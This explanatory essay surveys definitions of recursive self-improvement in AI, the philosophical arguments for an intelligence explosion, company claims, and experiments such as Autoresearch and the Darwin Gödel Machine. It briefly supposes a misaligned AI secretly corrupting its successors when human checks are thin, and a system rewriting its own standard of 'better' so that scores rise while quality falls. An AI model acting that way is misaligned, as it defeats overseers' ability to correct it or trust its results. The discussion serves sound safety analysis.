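# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it means, when it would begin and where it would stop

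## How AI systems are built, and the idea that they could build better ones

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a repeating process in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. People build the first system. Once a system can do AI research as well as its builders, it can build a successor that does the research better, and that successor can build the next. Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the name applies, but AI already does some of it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives examples from the past decade in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms and ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, to help write the code of new AI systems, and to run experiments on them. If the process became fast, people would have little time to find and correct faults in systems more capable than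 themselves.

### From an idea to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. To train the model, engineers write a program that repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs improve. AI researchers therefore change a model's abilities mainly by changing the training procedure, running it and examining the resulting model, and rarely edit those abilities directly.

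Researchers start with ideas for improving a model, such as a new layout for the network, a different rule for adjusting the parameters, or a better filter for the training text. Many of these ideas fail. Testing each one at full size would cost far too much, so researchers train pairs of small models that differ only in one change and compare them. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also have to decide whether a gain of half a per cent is real or luck. Researchers call skill at choosing which ideas to test and which results to believe "research taste."

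Ideas that work in small experiments go into the large training run, called pretraining. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting each fragment of an enormous body of text from what came before. A run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a bad design decision can waste all of it, which is why companies spend so much on testing ideas at small scale first. The resulting model is very good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant.

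Further training changes that. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, for instance by running a program against tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to use where nobody can define success exactly or confirm it soon. AI research includes both kinds of work. An engineer can check within minutes whether code runs faster, while a team may need a year to learn whether a line of research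 was worth starting.

The developer or an outside body then evaluates the model to measure what it can do. METR, a nonprofit that runs such evaluations, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks and fix any problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six separate times on every task in a larger set, around a thousand runs in all, and check the results for cheating. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review suspicious runs.

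By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold (or harness), a program that supplies the prompts, passes the model's commands to tools such as a code editor, returns the results and keeps notes between steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known scaffolds. The same model can produce different results when the software around it changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tested five models on the same tasks in two software set-ups, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the older one. Changing a scaffold requires no training run, so it is the least expensive way for an AI system to begin improving itself.

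### What goes in, and what counts as better

Building AI systems requires research labour, data and computing power, or compute. Research labour is the effort of whoever has the ideas, writes the code and interprets the results. Data includes text for pretraining, example answers, and tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies must divide their chips between testing ideas (experimental compute), the final training run (training compute), and running finished models for customers and their own staff. Once AI does the research, running models also provides research labour, so a company with more chips, or with models that need fewer chips each, can run more artificial researchers.

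Researchers can also get more capability from a given amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, rises as the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Suppose a company needs 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain standard. A year later, its researchers have found a better network layout and a better way to filter data, and they need only 25 units. A has risen fourfold. The company can train an equally capable model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would have needed 400 units with the old method. If it has also doubled its training compute to 200 units, it can train a model that would have needed 800.

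*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls that last figure "effective compute", the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers have discovered. Multipliers compound, so three unrelated discoveries that each raise efficiency by 30 per cent together raise it by about 120 per cent. Most arguments about RSI concentrate on A because more chips require factories and power stations, whereas a better algorithm requires ideas and experiments. An AI system could supply the ideas without waiting for anyone to build anything. It could not supply the experiments as easily because, as Cotra points out, testing an idea takes compute as well as labour.

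Researchers need a scale of capability to tell whether an AI system is better than its predecessor, and two are in wide use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

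METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are self-contained software work with automatic scoring. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may take much less or much more than two hours to do them.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, published the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence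 explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition when they quote him. Good still thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

"Unquestionably" is too strong for the premises. By Good's definition, the machine designs better than people do, but it might still be unable to design something better than itself. Even if it could, the next improvement after that might be smaller or take longer. Good also starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, so a reader who doubts that anyone will build one has no reason to accept the rest.

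### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic could see exactly what there was to deny. "Singularity" is his word for Good's explosion. His premises are these:

1. There will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
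3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence. He loosely dated the first step to within centuries and each later step to within decades. Every premise assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision by people or the AI systems to stop. Expecting governments to ban RSI is therefore consistent with his argument.

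Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should in principle be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He was more cautious about dates than Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

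The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation has a similar weakness, because beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because people who have trained one model can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and AI companies routinely do both. A critic could still argue that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people can create. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, but he doesn't prove them wrong.

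Only the third premise is specific to RSI. Chalmers argues for it by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something holds for every whole number. If AI₁ is the first AI+ system and AI₀ is its creator, then AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin. Its greater intelligence lets it design AI₂, a system that AI₀ could not have designed and that exceeds AI₁ by at least the same margin. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

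Chalmers names three ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer, and Chalmers suggests 100 times as a possible mark of superintelligence. If the gains halve each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Both sequences begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so nobody could tell them apart from the first successor alone.

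Measuring intelligence in percentages requires a scale, and Chalmers concedes that a critic could choose one, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which the argument fails. He also shows that the argument works without a notion of intelligence. It requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Other abilities would then rise too, to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. He thinks such a correlation is more likely for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

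Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before the end. The designers' speed and intelligence could each increase without the other, but a process that increased both would advance faster than one that increased only one of them.

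### The two premises that decide the matter

Applied to the way companies now build models, the argument depends on two claims. The first is that AI will reach the level of the best AI researchers. Chalmers's first premise concerns an average human, who could not improve a frontier model, so that standard is too low here. It is also too high in one respect, because, as Chalmers notes, a system far below human level overall could start the chain if it could design a significantly better system. The model needs skill at AI research, and it could have that while remaining poor at many other things.

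The other claim is that each gain in research ability yields a large enough further gain. This is a practical version of the proportionality thesis, and how much is "enough" depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find. The first claim could be true even if this one is false. In that case, AI systems would take over AI research and progress would speed up for a while, but the gains would shrink with each round until the process was no longer remarkable. Chalmers's middle premise needs much less defence than either claim, since AI developers routinely extend trained models.

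### Why the process could be dangerous

Ord gives several reasons to think that RSI might be extremely dangerous, most of them about its speed. Capabilities would probably advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. A rival a few months behind the leading developer would also be further behind in capabilities, making it more likely that one developer ends up dominant. Even if the process were slow, a single AI system whose aims differed from its makers' could deliberately corrupt every later system, provided that it did enough of the building and people checked too little of the work. Ord thinks these could be strong reasons against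 pursuing RSI at all, and he mentions restrictions ranging from careful monitoring to monthly limits on capability gains to bans on certain approaches.

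## What the term means, and why people disagree about it

OpenAI's policy blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the same month, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet". By then, staff at both companies were using AI agents for a good deal of their programming. The companies were describing fairly similar situations but using the term in two senses, and other writers use it in several more.

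### The main definitions

Nobody is sure who coined the term. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in 2001 and 2008, as an extension of Good's argument, and think he may have invented it. For Yudkowsky, the process is recursive because the system improves its own capacity to improve. A chess program that gets stronger with practice is improving itself, but in his sense it does so recursively only if practice also makes it better at learning from practice.

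Ord's usage in 2026 is much wider. He includes partial automation, in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest, and processes whose gains fade from one round to the next. OpenAI uses the loosest wording, applying the term "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". Taken literally, this includes a coding assistant that saves each engineer an hour a week. It also includes a single speed-up that never leads to another, since the wording does not mention rounds or successors.

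Favaro and Clark use one of the narrowest definitions of recursive self-improvement, "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This describes an ability, so a system that could build its successor but was never permitted to would seem to qualify. The definition also doesn't require the successor to be better or to build a successor of its own. Cunningham and colleagues take the definition to mean that a technology has fully automated its own improvement, which is probably what Favaro and Clark intended. Elsewhere in their essay, Favaro and Clark refer to "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests that they recognise lesser degrees of it.

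Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, define recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI helps with its own research and development, the improved systems help even more, and the cycle repeats. They do not require full autonomy, though they expect it would have the largest effects. Wen and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, stay closer to Yudkowsky. They require a gain to strengthen the system's capacity to produce later gains, and repeated optimisation alone does not show that it has.

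Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they chose to work with other terms, which they define as follows:

- A **feedback loop** exists when the outputs of a system today become inputs to it tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time, and so have most technologies.
- **R&D automatability** means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
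- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.
- An **intelligence explosion** occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

One of these conditions can hold without the others. AI research might be automatable while companies keep employing researchers, because the law requires it or organisations change slowly. A company might automate the work completely, and progress could still slow because good ideas become harder to find. Acceleration might sustain itself for a few years and then stop when some input runs short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's 1965 argument as an example of treating two of the conditions as one.

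### Four questions that separate the definitions

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. One is what the process changes. An AI system might alter its own parameters, rewrite its scaffold, or build a separate successor. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that rewrites itself, while Favaro and Clark write only about successors. The difference affects speed, because only a change to the scaffold avoids a new training run. It also affects oversight. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey with the same title as Wen's, that people can read a scaffold line by line. Nobody can read a neural network's parameters that way.

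Definitions also differ on who must do the work. Ord and OpenAI allow people and AI to share it, but Favaro and Clark's definition requires AI to do all of it, which can be read strictly or leniently. In one Anthropic project from April 2026, a group of agents designed every experiment in a study of AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A lenient reader could already call that project autonomous, while a strict one could insist that no system is fully autonomous as long as people provide its objective, chips or electricity. Most writers treat the choice of research goals as the important remaining human contribution.

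People also disagree about whether the ability to improve must itself improve. Yudkowsky's and Wen's definitions require this, which separates recursive self-improvement from ordinary optimisation. The requirement is easy to overlook because scores can rise whether or not it is met. Suppose an agent edits itself ten times and its score on a programming test rises each time. It may have become better at making edits, or it may have made ten improvements that its first version could have found. To tell these apart, a researcher could give the first and last versions the same unfamiliar system to improve, with the same amount of compute, and see which does better. Wen and colleagues compare the published evidence in a similar way, by whether gains transfer to new settings and whether the experimenters controlled the resources.

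The last question is whether progress must accelerate. A system that gets better at improving itself may still improve more slowly, because the problems may get harder at the same time. Suppose each round makes an AI system 10 per cent better at research, while the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work to find. After five rounds the system is about 61 per cent better at research but is progressing at about 65 per cent of its original pace. It meets Yudkowsky's condition, because its ability to improve itself has grown in every round. Ord would still call this RSI, despite the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues would say that it lacks self-sustaining acceleration, which requires growth to speed up while outside inputs stay fixed.

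### Five cases

The table applies the four questions to five cases, most of which at least one of the definitions above would count as RSI.

| Case | What changes? | Who does the work? | Does the ability to improve grow? | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed on computers | The next generation of chips | People, with design software | Yes: faster chips run the design software faster | No: steady progress has needed growing research effort |
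| A game program trained by self-play | The program's own parameters | The program, using a learning method that people wrote | Only within the game | No: the gains level off |
| An agent that edits its scaffold | The scaffold, while the model stays the same | The agent, usually against tests that people chose | Only if the new scaffold makes it a better editor | Not necessarily |
| A laboratory where AI writes most code but people choose the goals | Successor models | AI and people together | Yes for coding, less clearly for choosing goals | Perhaps, until human decisions hold it back |
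| A fully automated laboratory whose gains shrink | Successor models | AI | Yes, but by less each round | No, after the initial jump from automation |

Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for faster computers, which then run the design software for the next chips. If RSI means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, chip design clearly qualifies, but so does almost every technology since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. Steady progress in both semiconductors and agriculture has required more and more research effort, and nobody fears an explosion in either field. Chip design comes closer to RSI once AI helps lay out the chips that will train the next AI. Genewein and colleagues include AI-assisted hardware design among the weak forms of recursive improvement that are arguably already under way.

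Self-play is harder to classify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates which side is winning. A search procedure uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead and find better moves than the network would choose by itself. Training then adjusts the network to prefer those moves, which makes the next search more effective, and the cycle repeats until the program plays at a superhuman level. Genewein and colleagues count this as recursive improvement, but note that the program's design stays fixed and that such cycles often level off. Favaro and Clark's definition excludes it because AlphaZero cannot design another program.

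An agent that edits its own scaffold looks most like the original idea, and Chen and colleagues call it the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Whether the process is recursive depends on what the edits do. If the agent adds a tool for searching legal documents, it gets better at legal work but not at editing scaffolds. If it writes itself a better procedure for finding its own mistakes, the next round of editing may benefit. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on such systems, sets four conditions for including a system in its census. The system must use evidence from its own runs to produce a modification. The modification must affect its own data, scaffold or parameters. The modified system must carry out the next round, and the developers must report a numerical result on a named benchmark. These conditions are easy to check, but they do not require the modified system to be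 any better at modifying itself.

The laboratory in which people choose the goals matters most at present, because it resembles today's AI companies. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, while people still chose most of the research directions. OpenAI's and Ord's definitions cover this situation. Favaro and Clark's does not, even though they argue that progress would continue to compound under this arrangement. They expect this to happen even if AI never acquired good research taste, because each person could direct far more work than before.

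The fully automated laboratory with shrinking gains has the opposite problem. It meets Favaro and Clark's definition completely, since AI builds every successor without human help, but its progress would eventually stop speeding up. Someone worried about human control would still regard it as a momentous change, because AI systems would be designing one another without human involvement. An economist interested in growth might consider it fairly unimportant after the initial jump. Both reactions are reasonable, but if the two people debate using only the term RSI, they will tend to miss that they are worried about different things.

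### Scales and classifications

Several authors have replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed an early one with three levels in 2015, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. In weak RSI, a system optimises its performance inside a fixed algorithmic framework, so its returns must eventually diminish. An example is neural architecture search, where a program tries many layouts for a neural network. In strong RSI, the system improves its underlying ability to improve, which could start a feedback loop without an obvious limit. According to the same paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI.

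Yampolskiy's scale works well for a single program but is awkward to apply to a laboratory. The fully automated laboratory in the table improves its ability to improve, which puts it above weak RSI, but its returns still diminish. On this scale, diminishing returns result from a fixed framework, but they could equally result from the subject matter, if the best algorithms are hard to find. A system can therefore meet the main condition for strong RSI without the explosive consequences people associate with it.

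Favaro and Clark divide Anthropic's own history into five stages according to how much work AI does. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code. They then used chatbots for short snippets and, from 2025, coding agents that could write and edit whole files. In the present stage, agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, called "closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves. The stages are a useful account of who does the work and are easy to recognise from outside, but they don't measure the size of the gains. A company could move through all five while each new model brought less improvement than the last.

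Chen, Wang and Qu classify self-improvement along two axes. The first is what the system improves. It may improve its behaviour while in use, which includes revising answers and editing its scaffold, or its parameters through training. It may also improve its evaluator, which decides which results are better, or do AI research itself. The second axis is how closed the loop is, and it has three degrees. When an agent proposes a change to its scaffold and an engineer has to approve it, the human is "in the loop". If automatic tests approve the change and the engineer audits the outcome, the human is "on the loop". If the agent proposes, checks and applies the change with no human review, the loop is closed.

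They then sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 into the categories. They placed 393 under improvement during use, 340 under training, 318 under evaluation and 139 under automated research, with another 60 on theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of the work has a human on the loop, and very little of it has a closed loop. The sorting was fairly rough, since it relied mainly on keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. A more serious limitation is that companies publish only part of what they do. The survey is good evidence about published research, but it probably misses the most advanced work and is weak evidence about what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

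The survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external standard, such as a set of tests or the rules of chess. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the standard or the process that improves it, and nothing outside the system stays fixed. By this test, even a fully automated laboratory might be doing only bounded self-refinement if it optimised every successor for benchmarks that people had written. This requirement is stricter than Favaro and Clark's. The distinction matters because a system that rewrites its own standard for "better" could score higher and higher by that standard while getting worse by everyone else's.

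Chen and colleagues concede that their grid takes the objective as given. A system's position on the grid shows who checks results against the current standard, but not whether that standard is still the right one. The grid also cannot show how successive improvements are connected. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and finally its research methods appears in three separate cells, although the order and connection of those steps might be what makes the process recursive.

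Genewein and colleagues divide RSI by mechanism, using names borrowed from human evolution. "Genetic" RSI works through code and designs, such as better network layouts or chips, and is what people usually mean by the term in its narrowest sense. "Memetic" RSI works through reusable products of thought, including software tools, proofs and the data that one model produces for training the next. AlphaZero is an example, because its design stays fixed and all its improvement comes from games it has generated. "Cooperative" RSI works through specialisation: a group of agents saves resources by dividing the work, then uses them to add more agents and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this mechanism will matter much for AI, since today's "specialised" agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions.

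People have become vastly more capable over the past few thousand years mostly through culture and division of labour, with little help from genetic change. If AI develops in a similar way, much recursive improvement could happen without any system rewriting its own code, a possibility that the other classifications tend to miss. But AI systems, unlike humans, can also change their "genes" quickly, so the comparison with evolution may understate the importance of the genetic route.

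### Whether there is a "self"

The word "self" is another source of confusion. If Claude writes the code that trains the next Claude, the old model does not change and may be taken out of service. The new model has different parameters and perhaps a different design, so, read literally, one model has improved another. "Self" can also suggest that the system wants to improve itself, which no definition of RSI requires.

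Genewein and colleagues answer this in a footnote. They use "self" in a "purely structural" way, to mean only that the process refers back to itself, and they suggest that "recursive auto-improvement" would work as well. The unit that improves is AI as a technology, or one company's development process, and no particular model has to persist from one round to the next. The economic models support this reading. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps to produce still better algorithms. The equations would be the same whether one program repeatedly rewrote itself or each program built a new one to succeed it.

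An older tradition takes "self" literally. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, contains a complete description of its own code and rewrites any part of it once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. The proof must also account for later rewrites, so the design doesn't need a second program to improve the first, a third to improve the second, and so on. Such exact self-improvement is very demanding. Genewein and colleagues point out that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove. Present models have nothing close to complete self-knowledge, but they don't need it to help build a better successor. They can work as human engineers do, by trying things and measuring the results.

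The structural reading seems right about speed, but the literal objection has more force about responsibility. The phrase "self-improving AI" makes it easy to forget that people approve the budget and start the training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI use among its researchers, states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. While that is true, RSI is something a company does with AI, and the company could stop. The objection would weaken as AI took over more of those decisions, which is a reason to keep track of who makes them.

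### Company claims and the case for a broad term

Loose definitions also make it easy for companies to claim progress. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to engineer itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) quotes the supporting passage, which is mostly about people. It describes research projects that Codex had accelerated and engineers whose jobs had changed fundamentally within two months. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders can't work out from them how much of the new model's improvement came from the old one.

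OpenAI's usage has not been consistent either. Its June blueprint found early signs of RSI in existing systems. A newsletter from the same month, OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, gave practically the same definition but called RSI a "potential future capability". By September the company was reporting "progress toward RSI" and discussing "full RSI" without defining either. If RSI means only that AI accelerates AI development, then by OpenAI's own evidence it has already arrived, so reporting progress toward it makes sense only if the company has a more demanding meaning in mind. One stated goal of OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published later that month, was to find ways for people to remain part of "the self-improvement loop". Under Favaro and Clark's definition, a loop in which people still do essential work would not yet be RSI.

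The press has also mixed the senses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research, and Anthropic reported early signs of this. The same article included Clark's prediction of a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily conclude both that RSI had begun and that it was somewhat likely to begin within three years, and each conclusion is defensible under a different sense of the term.

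Some observers regard the term as a fashion. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, described companies and engineers taking advantage of the term's sudden prominence and reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI had opened an "RSI Lab". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also compared the term to AGI (artificial general intelligence), the older name for the industry's goal. He remarked that OpenAI's September report did not say what RSI stood for.

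The disagreement matters more because OpenAI wants American law to require companies to track their progress toward RSI. It has also called for the United States to lead international standards that would cover self-improving AI, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the June blueprint, objects that there is no agreed way to measure RSI. It also argues that building the blueprint around RSI moves AI policy away from consumer protection and competition and toward national security, where the leading companies become indispensable partners of the state and less like regulated businesses. OpenAI admits the measurement problem and asks the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop methods. The admission makes the proposal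 more honest, but the company's present claims are no easier to check.

There is still a good case for using the term broadly. If a law applied only once AI could build a successor with no human help, regulators would have no reason to act during the years when AI took over nine-tenths of the work. Much of the acceleration might come in those years, while people were still well placed to intervene. If the definition required accelerating progress, early gains would not show whether it had been met, as with Chalmers's two sequences, and nobody could apply the term with confidence until it was too late to be useful as a warning.

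A broad term is useful only if the person using it also says how much of the work AI is doing and how that has changed the pace of progress. Researchers have found the change in pace especially difficult to establish. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a study of how published papers support claims about RSI, cites earlier work that distinguishes improving the answer to a single task, lasting self-improvement, and RSI proper, which also requires the system to get better at making further improvements. The earlier work calls for independent evaluation and full reporting of costs. If costs go unreported, a company could triple the compute it uses for experiments, get better results, and attribute all of the gain to the AI systems doing its research.

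Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods. Three of the most informative would be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows each year inside the company, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Even measuring that share would require some judgment, because ideas often come from a person working with a model. OpenAI's September report gives other figures, including how much its researchers spend on agents and how many experiments they run. The company warns that the easiest indicators to collect, such as the amount of code its teams write, have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

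## What systems that improve themselves have shown so far

Companies publish little about how much of their progress comes from AI. But several research teams have built small systems that improve code in a loop, and have published the designs, scores and sometimes costs. Their experiments make it easier to examine whether an improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

### Changing code only after a proof

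The strictest design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). One part of the program interacts with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, while the other searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the initial code, how the environment may behave and what earns a reward. The designer also supplies a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

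The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It runs a rewrite only once it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present code).

If the machine keeps its present code, it can still search for a better rewrite, so it has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best one available to it, given its axioms and resources.

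Some rewrites would be easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which would clearly save more time than it takes if the machine will run for long. Most changes that AI engineers care about are harder to justify. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider giving a coding agent an extra testing tool. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and the underlying model's training, and nobody has axioms that would settle which. A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. If it contained a modern neural network, it might spend its whole lifetime searching for proofs and change almost nothing, which is the main practical reason nobody has built a full one.

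### Testing in place of proof

Researchers have since replaced the proof with a test. The usual loop runs as follows:

1. An AI agent reads the current code and the results of earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
2. A program runs the changed version on a set of tasks.
3. An automatic check gives it a score.
4. The loop keeps the change if the score is good enough and otherwise drops it.
5. The next round starts from code that the loop has kept.

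A test costs far less than a proof, but it shows only that the change helped on those tasks and on that occasion.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March 2026, is about as simple as an improvement loop can be. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks the result, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that in about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped and could be combined. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 per cent. Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, reports that the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

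Karpathy called the adjustments "real" and said he had not found them by hand. They were also small. Many changed constants in the training procedure, and some changed only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A lucky seed improves one run without improving the method, so the test probably accepted a few changes that helped only by chance, along with the real gains.

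The agent's underlying model, the five-minute limit and the measure of success all stayed fixed, so the agent was no better at research on its last attempt than on its first. For this reason, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes loops with fixed outer rules as precursors of RSI. To make the process recursive, someone would have to use the improved training code to build the model inside the agent, then compare the new agent with the old one on a fresh problem. Models the size of GPT-2 are much too weak to serve as the agent's model. Loops with fixed outer rules can still be very useful wherever a computer can measure success. As Willison noted, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant to make Liquid, the company's software for web page templates, 53 per cent faster.

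### An agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, applies the loop to the agent. It starts with one coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

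After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a second experiment, on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One successful edit let the agent replace a chosen passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. The underlying models, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed.

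Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improved agents were better at making further improvements. In a control run on SWE-bench, the original agent made every edit, including those to its improved descendants, and the best score reached 39 per cent. An unchanging improver could therefore account for 19 of the 30 points gained in the full run, while the other 11 are evidence of a recursive effect. The improved agents also broke their descendants less often. In the full run, 51.3 per cent of the agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the control.

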